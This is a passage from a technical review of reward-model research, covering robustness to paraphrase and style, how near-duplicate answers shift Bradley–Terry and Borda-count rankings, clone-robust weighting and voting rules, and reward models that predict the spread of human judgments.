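On Chat Hard, the total drop roughly halves, from 16.6 to 8.7 points. A little over half of this improvement comes from the regularized model's lower accuracy on the original texts, which has less room to fall. The drop from paraphrase hardly changes, even though the model was trained on paraphrases. Subtracting the paraphrase drop from the original accuracy gives about 64% on paraphrased Chat Hard pairs for the standard model and 60% for the regularized one.

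On Safety, the regularized model is much more robust to paraphrases but less accurate overall, both before and after the changes. Wu and colleagues suggest the accuracy is lower because HelpSteer2 has no explicit safety examples. The paraphrase figures for Reasoning are puzzling because that set consists of math and code, which the benchmark's description excludes from paraphrasing.

The researchers find it remarkable that training on paraphrases helps with such different changes. Part of the effect could come from the penalty making the model less responsive to everything, including quality, which would fit the lower accuracy on all four sets of original texts. This can't explain the whole effect, because accuracy on the altered texts rose in three of the four sets. The researchers also argue that accuracy on the original texts partly reflects overfitting to RewardBench, so losing some of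 it may not matter.

They also tested whether the regularized model leads to better answers. For each prompt, they drew 64 answers from a language model and kept each reward model's highest-scoring answer. In the best case, the regularized model's choice won 59% of comparisons with the standard model's choice. When they compared only answers of nearly equal length, it won 58%, 57% and 52% in three settings, with 100 to 250 comparisons in each. The 52% is indistinguishable from an even split. Llama-3-70B-Instruct both wrote the paraphrases and judged the comparisons, so human votes would be better evidence.

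### An early study of paraphrased candidates

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked in *Beyond the Binary*, which predates reWordBench, how well a reward model predicts the division of opinion in a population. They expected trouble when a prompt has several correct answers or when the two candidate responses are paraphrases of each other.

The researchers took 150 pairs, 25 from each of six datasets. Three annotators first sorted the pairs into these categories by majority vote, then each estimated how many out of ten people would prefer each answer. The researchers averaged the three estimates and treated the result as the population's preference. They say this worked better than asking annotators for their own preferences, but they didn't have a larger group vote on the pairs to check it.

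The reward model was a small, widely downloaded one from the Open Assistant project. The table shows how well its predictions correlated with the annotators' estimates and how far off they were on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The second number in each cell is for a modified version of the model.

| Category | Pairs | Correlation | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Several correct answers | 106 | 0.572, 0.626 | 0.263, 0.234 |
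| One correct answer | 44 | 0.802, 0.799 | 0.163, 0.158 |
| Candidates are paraphrases | 26 | 0.631, 0.652 | 0.176, 0.160 |
| Candidates differ | 124 | 0.640, 0.686 | 0.244, 0.219 |

The original model predicted preferences less well on prompts with several correct answers, but it did about as well on paraphrases as on the rest (correlations of 0.631 and 0.640), with a smaller average error. The body of the paper acknowledges this, but the abstract misleadingly reports weak correlations in both cases. With only 26 paraphrase pairs, the true correlation for paraphrases could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8.

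A correlation as high as 0.63 suggests that wording made some difference in these pairs. If it had made none, the annotators should have estimated five out of ten every time, leaving almost no variation for the reward model's scores to correlate with. They apparently expected people to prefer some wordings to others, and the reward model's scores partly matched their estimates.

The modified version uses synthetic votes. Padmakumar and colleagues asked a language model ten times which of two answers was better, with some randomness in its output to imitate a group of people. From the n = 10 votes they calculated a margin,

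m = |votes for one answer − n/2| / (n/2),

which is 1 if the votes are unanimous and 0 if they split evenly. The loss on a pair is then

−log σ(d − m),

where d is the score of the answer the human annotator preferred minus the score of the other.

Ideally, the two responses in an evenly split pair would get similar scores, but the margin does not pull their scores together. For such a pair m is 0, so the loss is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, which still pushes the recorded choice above the alternative. Contested pairs lose influence only relative to the others. When the two scores are equal, the push on the gap is σ(m), which is 0.5 for an evenly split pair and 0.73 for a unanimous one.

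The margin m also doesn't depend on which answer the synthetic votes favor. If all ten disagree with the human annotator, m is still 1, and training pushes harder toward the human's choice. Even with plenty of real votes, the margin would distort the prediction. Suppose 90% of people prefer A and nine of the ten synthetic votes agree, so that m = 0.8. The loss is lowest at a gap of about 2.9, which predicts 95% for A. Without the margin, the best gap is 2.2 and the prediction is 90%.

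The modified model improved in most categories, with the largest gain on PRISM, where the correlation rose from 0.472 to 0.658. But it was compared with the published reward model, and it came from a new training run with its own search for the best learning rate. The study reports no control run with the margin fixed at zero, so the gains may come partly from the new training run.

### Teaching a model to ignore style

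The loss −½ · [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)] does pull two scores together, because it is lowest at d = 0. It is equivalent to giving each of two equally good clips half a vote, as Christiano and colleagues did. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) use this loss in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* for pairs they label as ties. (Their printed formula has an extra minus sign that would push the scores apart, but the text makes clear that they meant to pull them together.) They also had a language model make answers better or worse in one respect, such as factual accuracy, to teach the reward model what should affect the score.

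Their main way of making ties is to put two existing answers under an unrelated question, where neither is useful, and label the pair a tie. They preferred this to paraphrasing. They argue that a language model can change the content by accident when it paraphrases, and that its rewordings don't resemble the differences between answers that a reward model will later score. They tried paraphrases too, and every kind of tie they tried gave better results than training without ties. The best results on their reconstruction of reWordBench came from rewriting the worse answer until its content matched the better one, which leaves mostly differences in style.

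*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides the reward model's internal representation of an answer into two parts and uses only the first to compute the score. A second network is trained to predict people's choices from the other part, while the representation is adjusted to make those predictions fail. Anything that helps predict choices should therefore end up in the first part, and everything else in the second.

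As a test, they took a set of human preferences, added the opening "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones, and trained reward models on the result. In the test data, the opening appeared equally often in preferred and rejected answers. A standard reward model lost 11.4 points of accuracy compared with one trained on clean data, while their model lost 1.7.

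This is useful if the opening is an artifact. But when only one answer in a training pair had the opening, that answer was preferred about 94% of the time, which could also happen if people really liked the phrase. A model that learns to ignore an artifact like this would probably also ignore a phrase people really liked. Yang and colleagues avoid having to tell the two apart by assuming that length and style are irrelevant to the true reward.

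Other researchers try to remove the effect of a specific feature on scores. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) trains reward models so that scores are statistically independent of a chosen feature, such as length. It notes that independence is necessary for the feature to have no effect, but not sufficient. For example, scores could be unrelated to length overall because the model favors long answers on half the prompts and short ones on the other half. Comparing a long and a short version of the same answer would be a better test, but it is very hard to cut an answer from 100 words to 50 without changing anything else. The longer of the two necklace answers in *Diverging Preferences*, for instance, contained advice that the shorter one lacked.

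Formatting is easier to isolate, because software can strip it and leave every word in place. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses 500 pairs of responses, each with and without formatting, to find ten internal features of a reward model that respond to formatting marks. It then sets those features to zero during scoring. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models when a formatted wrong answer was compared with a plain correct one. It fell by 5.1 points when the correct answer had the better formatting, and by 1.0 point when both answers had the same formatting.

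The last figure is small, so most of the ability to judge content probably survived. The loss was sometimes larger when the team reused the features from one reward model on another, and one model's accuracy on equally formatted answers fell from 73.8% to 63.4%. Sun and colleagues suggest that this model uses the same features to judge clarity or structure.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that reward models also favor answers in the style of particular language models, a subtler influence than formatting. On average, this preference is associated with about 1% of the variance in how reward models rank answers, but for some reward models the figure is 4% to 16%.

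### When people care about the difference

Training a reward model to ignore style improves it only if people ignore style too. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared reward models' choices with people's. They had a language model rewrite answers to be longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, and tried to keep everything else the same. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, while the human majority chose it 33.7% of the time. Reward models and people agreed far more often on lists than on length.

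The researchers then trained the reward models against each feature by rewriting rejected answers to include it and leaving the preferred answers unchanged. Disagreement with the human majority fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. For lists, it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the models had favored lists about as often as people did and now favored them too little. With 100 pairs, that increase could be due to chance, but it is what one would expect from penalizing a feature people like.

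The votes on length were also rarely unanimous. The agreement rate that Bharadwaj and colleagues publish implies that all three annotators agreed on only 14 of the 89 pairs with a clear majority, whereas random voting would produce about 22 unanimous pairs. On the other 75 pairs, the "human preference" on length is a two-to-one vote, so a reward model that matched it would still contradict one of the three annotators. Nobody judged the same pair twice, so there is no way to tell from the votes whether the dissenters consistently preferred longer answers.

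If most people prefer the brisk answer A about the friend's partner to its gentler rewording A′, penalizing the difference in scores removes a real preference. If half always prefer A and half always prefer A′, equal scores hide a disagreement that a model could act on if it knew who was asking. Such splits may be common, since style accounts for at least half of the causes of disagreement that Zhang and colleagues identified.

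The methods differ in how much they risk here. Wu and colleagues told their paraphraser to keep the style as well as the meaning. If it did, their regularizer teaches a model to ignore word choice but still lets length and tone affect the score. Srivastava and colleagues make the stronger assumption that the link between an answer's qualities and its reward would stay the same if someone else did the labeling. This by definition rules out genuine disagreement over content as well as style.

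Some personal preferences survive rewording. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can tell which answer suits a particular user. A language model rewrote all the answers in different vocabulary and sentence structure, and the difference between suitable and unsuitable answers remained. But the benchmark defines what suits a user by a list of aspects the answer should satisfy, so it is better evidence about preferences for content than about preferences for tone.

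Wu and colleagues trained reward models to score each paraphrase close to its original, but nobody judged the paraphrases. A developer could check whether the paraphrases deserve similar scores by showing annotators a few hundred answers next to their paraphrases and repeating some of the pairs. The results would support treating the two texts as interchangeable only if annotators split evenly between them and chose inconsistently when a pair was repeated.

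## How near-duplicate answers distort averaged preferences

Even if a reward model gives every paraphrase exactly the same score as its original, the number of paraphrases in the training data can change which meaning gets the highest score. When people disagree about substance and some answers appear in more versions than others, wording unrelated to the votes does more than slow learning, contrary to what Yu and colleagues assume.

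### Bradley–Terry scores and Borda count

Some influences on a vote, such as the annotator's identity or the day of the week, are not inputs to the reward model. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call these influences *hidden context*. They prove that Bradley–Terry scores fitted to pooled votes rank the answers by *Borda count*, an answer's average chance of beating the answers in the set. The name comes from an 18th-century voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked lower on a ballot.

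Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Assume unlimited votes, with every pair of answers compared equally often, and let each answer have its own score. If P(y, z) is the share of people who prefer y to z, the loss is lowest when, for every answer y,

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y, z).

The right-hand side is y's Borda count. The left-hand side increases with r(y) and is the same function of r(y) for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. Ernst Zermelo published this equation in 1929, in work on scoring tournaments, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

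Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an answer's Borda count is its average percentile, which is the share of answers in the set that it beats for each person, averaged over people. Percentiles don't measure how strongly anyone feels, and they depend on what else is in the set. Adding ten versions of a bad answer raises the percentile of every better answer.

Near-duplicate answers would do no harm if everyone's votes came from one shared set of Bradley–Terry scores, because fitting would then recover the same ranking from any mix of answers. The number of near-duplicates matters only when no single set of scores can reproduce the win rates, which is common when people want different things.

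Real reward models follow the theorem only approximately, because one network has to score all answers to all prompts. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features can rank one answer above another that every annotator prefers.

### Two extra copies change the winner

In the earlier question about the friend's partner, answer A is to tell the friend and B is to keep quiet. This time the third answer, C, is "Drop hints until they work it out." Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 90% prefer B to C, and 55% prefer A to C. Comparing an answer with itself or an exact copy counts as 0.50.

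| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average, one copy of each | Average, three copies of B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

With one copy of each answer, B leads A by 0.60 to 0.55, because almost everyone prefers silence to hints. B's fitted Bradley–Terry score is 0.22 higher than A's, which predicts that 45% of people would choose A over B, but 60% actually do.

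If we add two exact duplicates of B, A's average becomes (0.50 + 3 × 0.60 + 0.55)/5 = 0.57, and B's becomes (0.40 + 3 × 0.50 + 0.90)/5 = 0.56. A is now ahead, although nobody's preferences have changed.

Extra copies of B hurt B because each one adds another comparison with B to every answer's average. A wins 60% of those comparisons, while B can only tie with itself, so each copy gives A an advantage of 0.10. Extra copies of A would help A by the same amount per copy. Extra copies of C would help B, which does 0.35 better against C than A does.

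The three win rates can't come from one set of Bradley–Terry scores. If 60% prefer A to B and 90% prefer B to C, the formula implies that 93% prefer A to C, but 55% do.

The duplicates put A first only by accident, though some people will think A deserved to win because a majority prefers it to each of the others. Two more copies of C would put B back in front. Giving each of the three copies of B one third of the usual weight removes the effect of copying. A's average is then (0.50 + 0.60 + 0.55)/3 = 0.55 again, and B's is 0.60.

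The number of near-duplicates depends heavily on the language model that writes the candidate answers. Halpern and colleagues point out that such models tend to produce many versions of a few common answers. Duplicates can therefore easily occur in data like Ouyang and colleagues', with four to nine answers per prompt. If each prompt has only two answers, each answer is compared with only one other, and the distortion can arise only if the network generalizes from similar prompts.

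### Independence of clones

Borda count lacks a property that Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987, called *independence of clones*. Two candidates are clones if every voter ranks them next to each other, in either order. A voting rule is independent of clones if adding or removing a clone never changes whether a candidate outside the group of clones wins, or which outside candidate wins.

Conitzer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a group choosing a restaurant. A Chinese restaurant beats an Indian one by 52% to 48%. Then someone suggests treating the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options, and its supporters split evenly, with 26% choosing each floor. If the option with the most first choices wins, the Indian restaurant now wins with 48%. They say that restaurants will rarely be clones but chatbot answers may often be. They also say that Borda count "badly violates" independence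 of clones.

### Weighting answers by how much space they have

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, adapt Tideman's idea to reward models. They treat each answer as a point in space, such as its embedding, and call answers that lie close together approximate clones. A training method is *robust to approximate clones* if, for any set of answers and any tolerance δ, there is a distance ε such that adding a new answer within ε of an existing one has two results:

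- The new answer and its neighbor get scores within δ of each other.
- No existing answer's score changes by more than δ.

This condition is stricter than Tideman's because it requires all the scores, not just the winner, to stay nearly the same. It applies when the votes in the data match the true win rates. If votes are scarce, a near-duplicate adds useful new information, and the scores should be allowed to change.

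The standard method fails even when the added answer is an exact copy. Procaccia and colleagues prove this with three groups of people, making up 40%, 30% and 30% of the population. From best to worst, the first group ranks three answers a, b, c, the second c, a, b, and the third b, c, a. Answer a has the highest Borda count at 0.53, followed by b at 0.50 and c at 0.47. Adding one copy of c, the lowest-scoring answer, raises b to 0.535 and lowers a to 0.51, so b wins.

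A developer can merge exact copies before training, but with near-duplicates the result would depend on a similarity cutoff. Procaccia and colleagues instead keep all the answers and change their weights. The weight w(y) is the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to y than to any other answer in the data. Their loss is

−Σ w(y) · w(z) · P(y, z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z)) + (λ/2) · Σ w(y) · r(y)².

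The first sum runs over pairs of answers. The second is a small penalty on extreme scores. The standard version also has this penalty, but without the weights. If the answers are spread evenly over the space, all weights are equal and the two methods give the same result.

In their illustration, the space is a square with corners at 0 and 1, and three answers at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a near-duplicate of the third answer is added at (0.9, 1), it gets a weight of 0.395 and the third answer's weight falls to 0.025, while the first two answers keep 0.34 and 0.24. Together, the near-duplicates have a weight of 0.42, not much more than the 0.375 the third answer had alone. But that weight is split very unevenly between them, so if people do care which wording they get, the positions of the two points largely determine whose votes count.

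The new scores rank answers by a weighted Borda count, in which beating y counts in proportion to w(y). In the example, this is how weights of one third restore B's lead of 0.60 to 0.55. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the method is robust to approximate clones, assuming that people vote according to the Bradley–Terry formula and that each person's valuation of an answer changes only gradually as the answer moves through the space. In the proof, the change in scores shrinks with the square root of the distance, so halving the change can require a duplicate four times closer. The required closeness also depends on the other answers, so the theorem doesn't give a similarity cutoff that works for every prompt.

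### Describing Paris

To test the method, Procaccia and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write descriptions of Paris that focused on food, art or romance. They then used it to simulate tourists choosing between two descriptions. 40% of the tourists really liked romance, were mildly interested in art and had no interest in food. Another 30% ranked food first, then romance, then art, and the remaining 30% ranked art first, then food, then romance.

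One dataset of 1,000 comparisons used the three topics equally often. A second added "restaurants" as a fourth topic, so about half its descriptions were about food in some form. This changed the topic with the highest average score from romance to art under the standard method, but scores under the weighted method hardly changed and romance still had the highest average.

Borda count predicts this switch. If the tourists follow their stated tastes, 70% choose romance over art, 70% choose art over food, and 60% choose food over romance. With three topics, the averages are 0.53 for romance, 0.50 for art and 0.47 for food. Doubling the food descriptions raises art to 0.55 and lowers romance to 0.50, because the tourists usually prefer art to food and food to romance.

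The study is a useful check that the effect survives in a neural network trained on one vote per pair. Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that it provides little evidence of how often the problem occurs. They gave the population circular preferences, and ordinary answers to "Describe Paris" might not fall into such distinct categories. Descriptions of restaurants are also looser duplicates of one another than paraphrases are.

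The weights are hard to judge. The team estimated them by drawing 100,000 random points from a cube with up to 1,500 dimensions and finding the description nearest to each point. They concede that much of this cube may not correspond to any reasonable answer. A random point in so many dimensions is far from every real description, so the nearest one may not be especially unusual. Romance also ranked first in a second version, which kept the points closer to the observed descriptions.

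### When everyone prefers one wording

So far the copies of B have been interchangeable. Suppose instead that everyone finds B′, the rewording of B, slightly worse worded than B. In the original question, with only A and B, 60% of people prefer A. When we add B′, the same 60% prefer A to B′, and everyone chooses B over B′.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against B′ | Average against the other two | Weighted average |
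| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.550 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.575 |
| B′ | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.325 |

B now beats A by 0.70 to 0.60, even though a 60% majority prefers A on substance. B gets full credit because everyone prefers it to a clumsier version of itself, while A has no such version to beat. Adding a slightly worse rewording of A would put A back in front, by 0.73 to 0.60. Anyone who can add candidates to the data could promote an answer this way.

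Weighting does not solve the problem. The last column gives A half the total weight and B and B′ a quarter each. It includes each answer's comparison with itself. B's weighted average is 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 1.00 = 0.575, which is still higher than A's 0.55.

Procaccia and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this case because their model assumes that people who value two answers almost equally choose each about half the time. Here everyone slightly prefers B to B′ and chooses it every time. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to these unanimous votes gives an enormous difference in value, so B and B′ don't count as near-duplicates in the model, however similar their texts are.

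How much this matters depends on how lopsided votes between paraphrases are. If a share q of people prefer B to B′, B's weighted average is 0.325 + 0.25q, which passes A's when q exceeds 0.9. Without weights, B passes A when q exceeds 0.8. Weighting puts A back ahead of B only if between 80% and 90% of people prefer B to B′. Votes this lopsided are plausible when two texts appear side by side and one has an obvious flaw.

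Treating B and B′ as tied returns A to first place, because B's weighted average falls to 0.45, against 0.55 for A. But the scores then no longer rank the better wording higher. A developer could keep the votes between B and B′ for a separate step that chooses a wording once the meaning is settled.

### Weights depend on the measure of distance

Changing how a developer measures similarity changes the weights, and sometimes the winner. In the example with hints, B leads A only if C has more than about 22% of the total weight. Giving each of the three meanings one third of the weight puts B ahead, but so would many other choices.

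Suppose the developer uses embeddings that place "tell them" and "don't tell them" close together, as Hoche and colleagues' results suggest they might. A and B would share one region and get 25% each, leaving 50% for C. B's lead would grow to 0.675 against 0.55, only because the embedding treats two opposite answers as near-duplicates. Such an embedding also strains the theorem's assumption about gradual change, since a tiny step in the space reverses what people want.

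Weighting can also give isolated answers too much influence. Procaccia and colleagues interpret their weighted loss as an estimate of the loss on every possible answer, with each missing answer represented by its nearest neighbor in the data. A strange answer far from all the others therefore represents a large region and gets a large weight, even if nobody would ever write the answers in that region. Every other answer's score then depends heavily on how well it does against the strange one.

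*Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud, 2025) studies such weights more generally, including for benchmark tasks and for the questions in voting advice applications. It proposes that good weights should be symmetric, continuous and clone-proof, and offers a way to construct them in Euclidean space. These requirements take the distances as given, so a developer can't use them to choose an embedding. Similarly, Halpern and colleagues note that the weighted reward model reduces the need to find and remove duplicates, but someone still has to specify when two answers count as close.

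### Voting rules that resist clones

Tideman's definition is based on how people rank answers and requires no measure of distance. B and B′ are perfect clones by that definition because everyone ranks them next to each other. A voting rule that is independent of clones therefore keeps A in first place. One such rule is instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices. Another is Ranked Pairs, which accepts majority results from the largest margin down and skips any that would create a cycle.

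However, perfect clones are rare when many people vote. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) examines what happens when a few voters rank another candidate between the two clones. Suppose 100 people rank three candidates a, b, c, another 100 rank them c, b, a, and one person ranks them a, c, b. All but one of the 201 voters put a and b next to each other, and a wins. If a drops out, its near-clone b should win, but c beats b 101 to 100. Any rule that follows the majority when only two candidates remain can fail this way, however small the share of voters who separate the near-clones.

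That requirement may be too strict, since half of these voters rank candidate a first and nearly all the others rank it last. Delemazure therefore also considers a weaker requirement, that at least one of the two near-clones can be removed without changing the outcome. With four or more candidates, instant-runoff voting and Ranked Pairs can fail even it.

Clone-resistant rules do better in real votes than the theorems suggest. Delemazure analyzed 2,581 small votes in which five people each ranked four statements that a language model had written to summarize the group's opinions. When four of the five people ranked two statements next to each other, removing one of the two preserved the outcome, as independence requires, in 85% of cases under instant-runoff voting and 83% under Ranked Pairs, both of which are clone-resistant. Under Borda count, which is not clone-resistant, it did so in 71%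 of cases.

According to Halpern and colleagues, training only on the majority's choice for each pair replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. A would win both worked examples under this rule. But Copeland isn't independent of clones either. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each answer has one win, and adding a copy of B gives A a second win. Using only the majority's choice also discards the soft labels, so a 51% preference looks the same as a unanimous one.

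Halpern and colleagues also discuss *maximal lotteries*, which assign probabilities to answers instead of picking one. The probabilities are chosen so that no other lottery would win more than half of its comparisons against this one. If one answer beats every other by majority, as A does in both examples, it gets all the probability. Exact copies don't affect the result, but near-duplicates can, however similar they are. For instance, a rewording of A that 50.1% of people prefer to the original could take all of A's probability, although in this case the advice would stay the same.

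These rules choose among answers that people have already compared, but a reward model has to score answers that nobody has judged. Nash learning from human feedback handles unjudged answers by training a model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then training the policy to do well in those comparisons against any other policy. For a single prompt with a fixed list of answers and no penalty for departing from the original model, its solution is a maximal lottery, so it has the same protection against exact copies and the same sensitivity to near-duplicates.

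## Reward models that predict a distribution of judgments

Voting rules that resist clones still produce one ranking or one lottery for everybody. A reward model can instead predict how much judgments of an answer will vary. If the predictions are accurate, a developer can find the answers that divide people without collecting several votes on each one.

### From one number to a spread

In the simplest version, the reward model returns two numbers for an answer, an average score r and a standard deviation s. It treats each judgment as a random draw from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with that average and spread. An annotator picks A over B if the draw for A is higher, so

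P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²) ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both standard deviations are 1, A gets 76% of the votes. With standard deviations of 3, it gets only 59%. The formula goes back to work by Louis Thurstone in 1927.

Another version assigns a probability to each of several score levels. The chance that A wins is then the probability that A's level is higher than B's, plus half the probability of a tie. This version can represent an answer that half the people rate 1 and half rate 5. A bell curve would put most judgments of that answer in the middle, where there are none.

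Siththaranjan and colleagues call both versions *distributional preference learning*. The training loss is −log P for each recorded choice, as with Bradley–Terry, but the formula for P is different. Annotators never state a score, so the model has to infer the spread from patterns across many pairs. Suppose an answer with an average of 0 is compared with two others, with averages of −1 and 1 and standard deviations of 1. If the first answer's own standard deviation is 1, it wins 76% of votes against the weaker answer and 24% against the stronger. If its standard deviation is 3, it wins 62% and 38%. Training therefore gives a wide distribution to answers that do almost as well against strong answers as against weak ones. When a prompt has only two answers, however, the network has one vote share from which to estimate four numbers, an average and a standard deviation for each answer, so it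 has to rely on similar prompts as well.

Siththaranjan and colleagues stress that the spread is meant to show the effect of hidden context, not a shortage of data, and unlimited data would not shrink it to zero. But their definition of hidden context includes momentary errors of judgment as well as differences between people. A wide distribution can therefore come from response noise or from persistent disagreement, and Saravanan and colleagues proved that it is impossible to tell the two apart from anonymous votes on a pair.

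### Two instructions in one dataset

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset. In half of the comparisons, annotators were instructed to pick the more helpful and honest answer, and in the other half the less harmful one. A reward model trained on the mixture does not receive the instruction as input, so the instruction is hidden context that the researchers could add or remove.

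They measured its effect with a ratio borrowed from regression:

r² = V / (V + average of s² over all answers), where V is the variance of the average scores across answers.

An r² of 1 means that the text of an answer fully determines its score, and 1 − r² is the share of variation that the model attributes to hidden context. For the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the mixture. For the version with score levels, the values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

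Both versions detected the mixing. But for the helpfulness data alone, one version's estimate of the variation due to hidden context was 11% and the other's was 37%, so the ratio is only useful for comparing datasets under the same kind of model.

The researchers also tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply. Each test pair had one safe answer and one harmful answer. They used the distributional models to score answers in two ways, by the average predicted judgment and by the score that 99% of predicted judgments would exceed. The second method is risk-averse because a few very low predicted judgments are enough to give an answer a low score.

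| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, by average | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Score levels, by average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
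| Score levels, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional models did worse on jailbreaks than the standard model when they used average scores, so the improvement comes entirely from the cautious scoring. Cautious scoring works here because helpful but harmful answers did well under one instruction and badly under the other. But it would also lower the score of any other answer with a wide spread of scores, including good advice that some people find too blunt.

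The experiment shows that a predicted spread can reveal a conflict the researchers built into the data, but that conflict was between two instructions. Testing whether it also reveals ordinary disagreement requires several votes on the same pair.

### What soft labels can do

Zhang and colleagues used individual annotators' votes from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They first trained ordinary Bradley–Terry models on the majority's choices, then measured the average probability each model gave to the answer it scored higher in new pairs. On MultiPref, this probability was 0.798 for pairs on which annotators diverged and 0.786 for pairs on which nobody opposed the majority. On HelpSteer2, it was slightly lower for pairs on which annotators diverged, at 0.722 compared with 0.751.

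Majority labels make this hard to avoid because they turn a 3–1 vote and a 4–0 vote into the same training example. *Soft labels*, the fractions of annotators who preferred each answer, keep the difference. In training, these fractions weight the losses for the two possible choices, as p and 1 − p do in the average Bradley–Terry loss. Training on every vote separately has the same effect. When Zhang and colleagues did that on MultiPref, the average probability fell to 0.663 for diverging pairs and 0.669 for agreed ones. The model became less decisive even on pairs where annotators had agreed.

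A Bradley–Terry model trained on soft labels should, in theory, give contested pairs smaller reward gaps. But it has to predict the vote share of a new pair from the text alone, and its training labels are noisy. With four annotators per pair and an evenly divided population, the standard error of a soft label is 0.25. Even a perfect prediction of the vote share would not distinguish indifference from disagreement, because either can split the votes evenly.

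### Detecting contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues' own model predicts a mean and a variance for each response's reward, and it also learns from how strongly annotators preferred one response to the other. If the reward drawn for A exceeds the reward drawn for B by at least 1.5, the model predicts a significant preference for A. A difference between 0.5 and 1.5 means a slight preference, and a difference within 0.5 of zero means a tie. Training brings the predicted share of each label close to its share among the annotators.

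For HelpSteer2, they also trained a classifier that predicts the share of annotators giving each rating from 1 to 5.

They then ranked test pairs by how contested each model predicted them to be. An ordinary model predicts that a pair is contested when the gap between the scores is small, and the mean-and-variance model does so when the gap is small compared with the two standard deviations. They measured success by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen diverging pair ranks above a randomly chosen non-diverging pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

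| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy, AUROC | HelpSteer2: accuracy, AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.663, 0.458 | 0.683, 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all votes | 0.648, 0.438 | 0.678, 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, Siththaranjan and colleagues' loss | 0.533, 0.549 | 0.574, 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, with strength of preference | 0.664, 0.615 | 0.684, 0.582 |
| Classifier over ratings | – | 0.659, 0.648 |

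The best distributional model's AUROC is 0.16 higher than the best ordinary model's on each dataset. This is a real gain, but the ordinary models score slightly below chance, and a model with an AUROC of 0.615 still ranks the wrong pair higher almost four times in ten. Each figure could also be off by about 0.07, because each dataset has only about 500 test pairs. The original loss did poorly on accuracy, perhaps because it ignores ties and treats slight and significant preferences alike.

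Some evidence suggests that the predicted spread responds to content. Zhang and colleagues ran the classifier on answers to WildBench, a collection of real user requests, and read the 50 prompts whose answers it rated most divisive. In 21 of them, one model had done the task and another had refused, and another eight prompts were underspecified. They do not report how common these cases are in the rest of WildBench, so it is unclear how much better the classifier is than picking prompts at random.

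Learning from the full set of ratings seems to help elsewhere too. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) reports that models trained to predict whole rating distributions often track the variance of human ratings better than models trained to predict the variance directly. Its models also overestimated disagreement on items where people agreed, and underestimated the difference in disagreement between those items and contested ones.

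### Fixing the scale with two thresholds

A predicted standard deviation of 2 can't be interpreted until the scale is fixed. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that plain comparisons determine neither the zero point nor the scale of the mean-and-variance model. Adding a constant to every average leaves the predicted votes unchanged, and so does multiplying every average and standard deviation by the same positive number. For example, averages of 1 and 0 with standard deviations of 1 predict a 76% vote for A, and so do averages of 10 and 0 with standard deviations of 10.

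Stretching the scale doesn't affect Siththaranjan and colleagues' r², because it multiplies both parts of the ratio equally. Zhang and colleagues' cutoffs at 0.5 and 1.5 prevent stretching, since it would make ties rarer. But a developer needs a fixed reference point to interpret the standard deviation of a single answer.

Fang and colleagues add two quality thresholds, t₁ and t₂, which they call anchors. Let q₁ and q₂ be the shares of judgments that put an answer above each one. Under a bell curve,

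q₁ = Φ((r − t₁)/s) and q₂ = Φ((r − t₂)/s).

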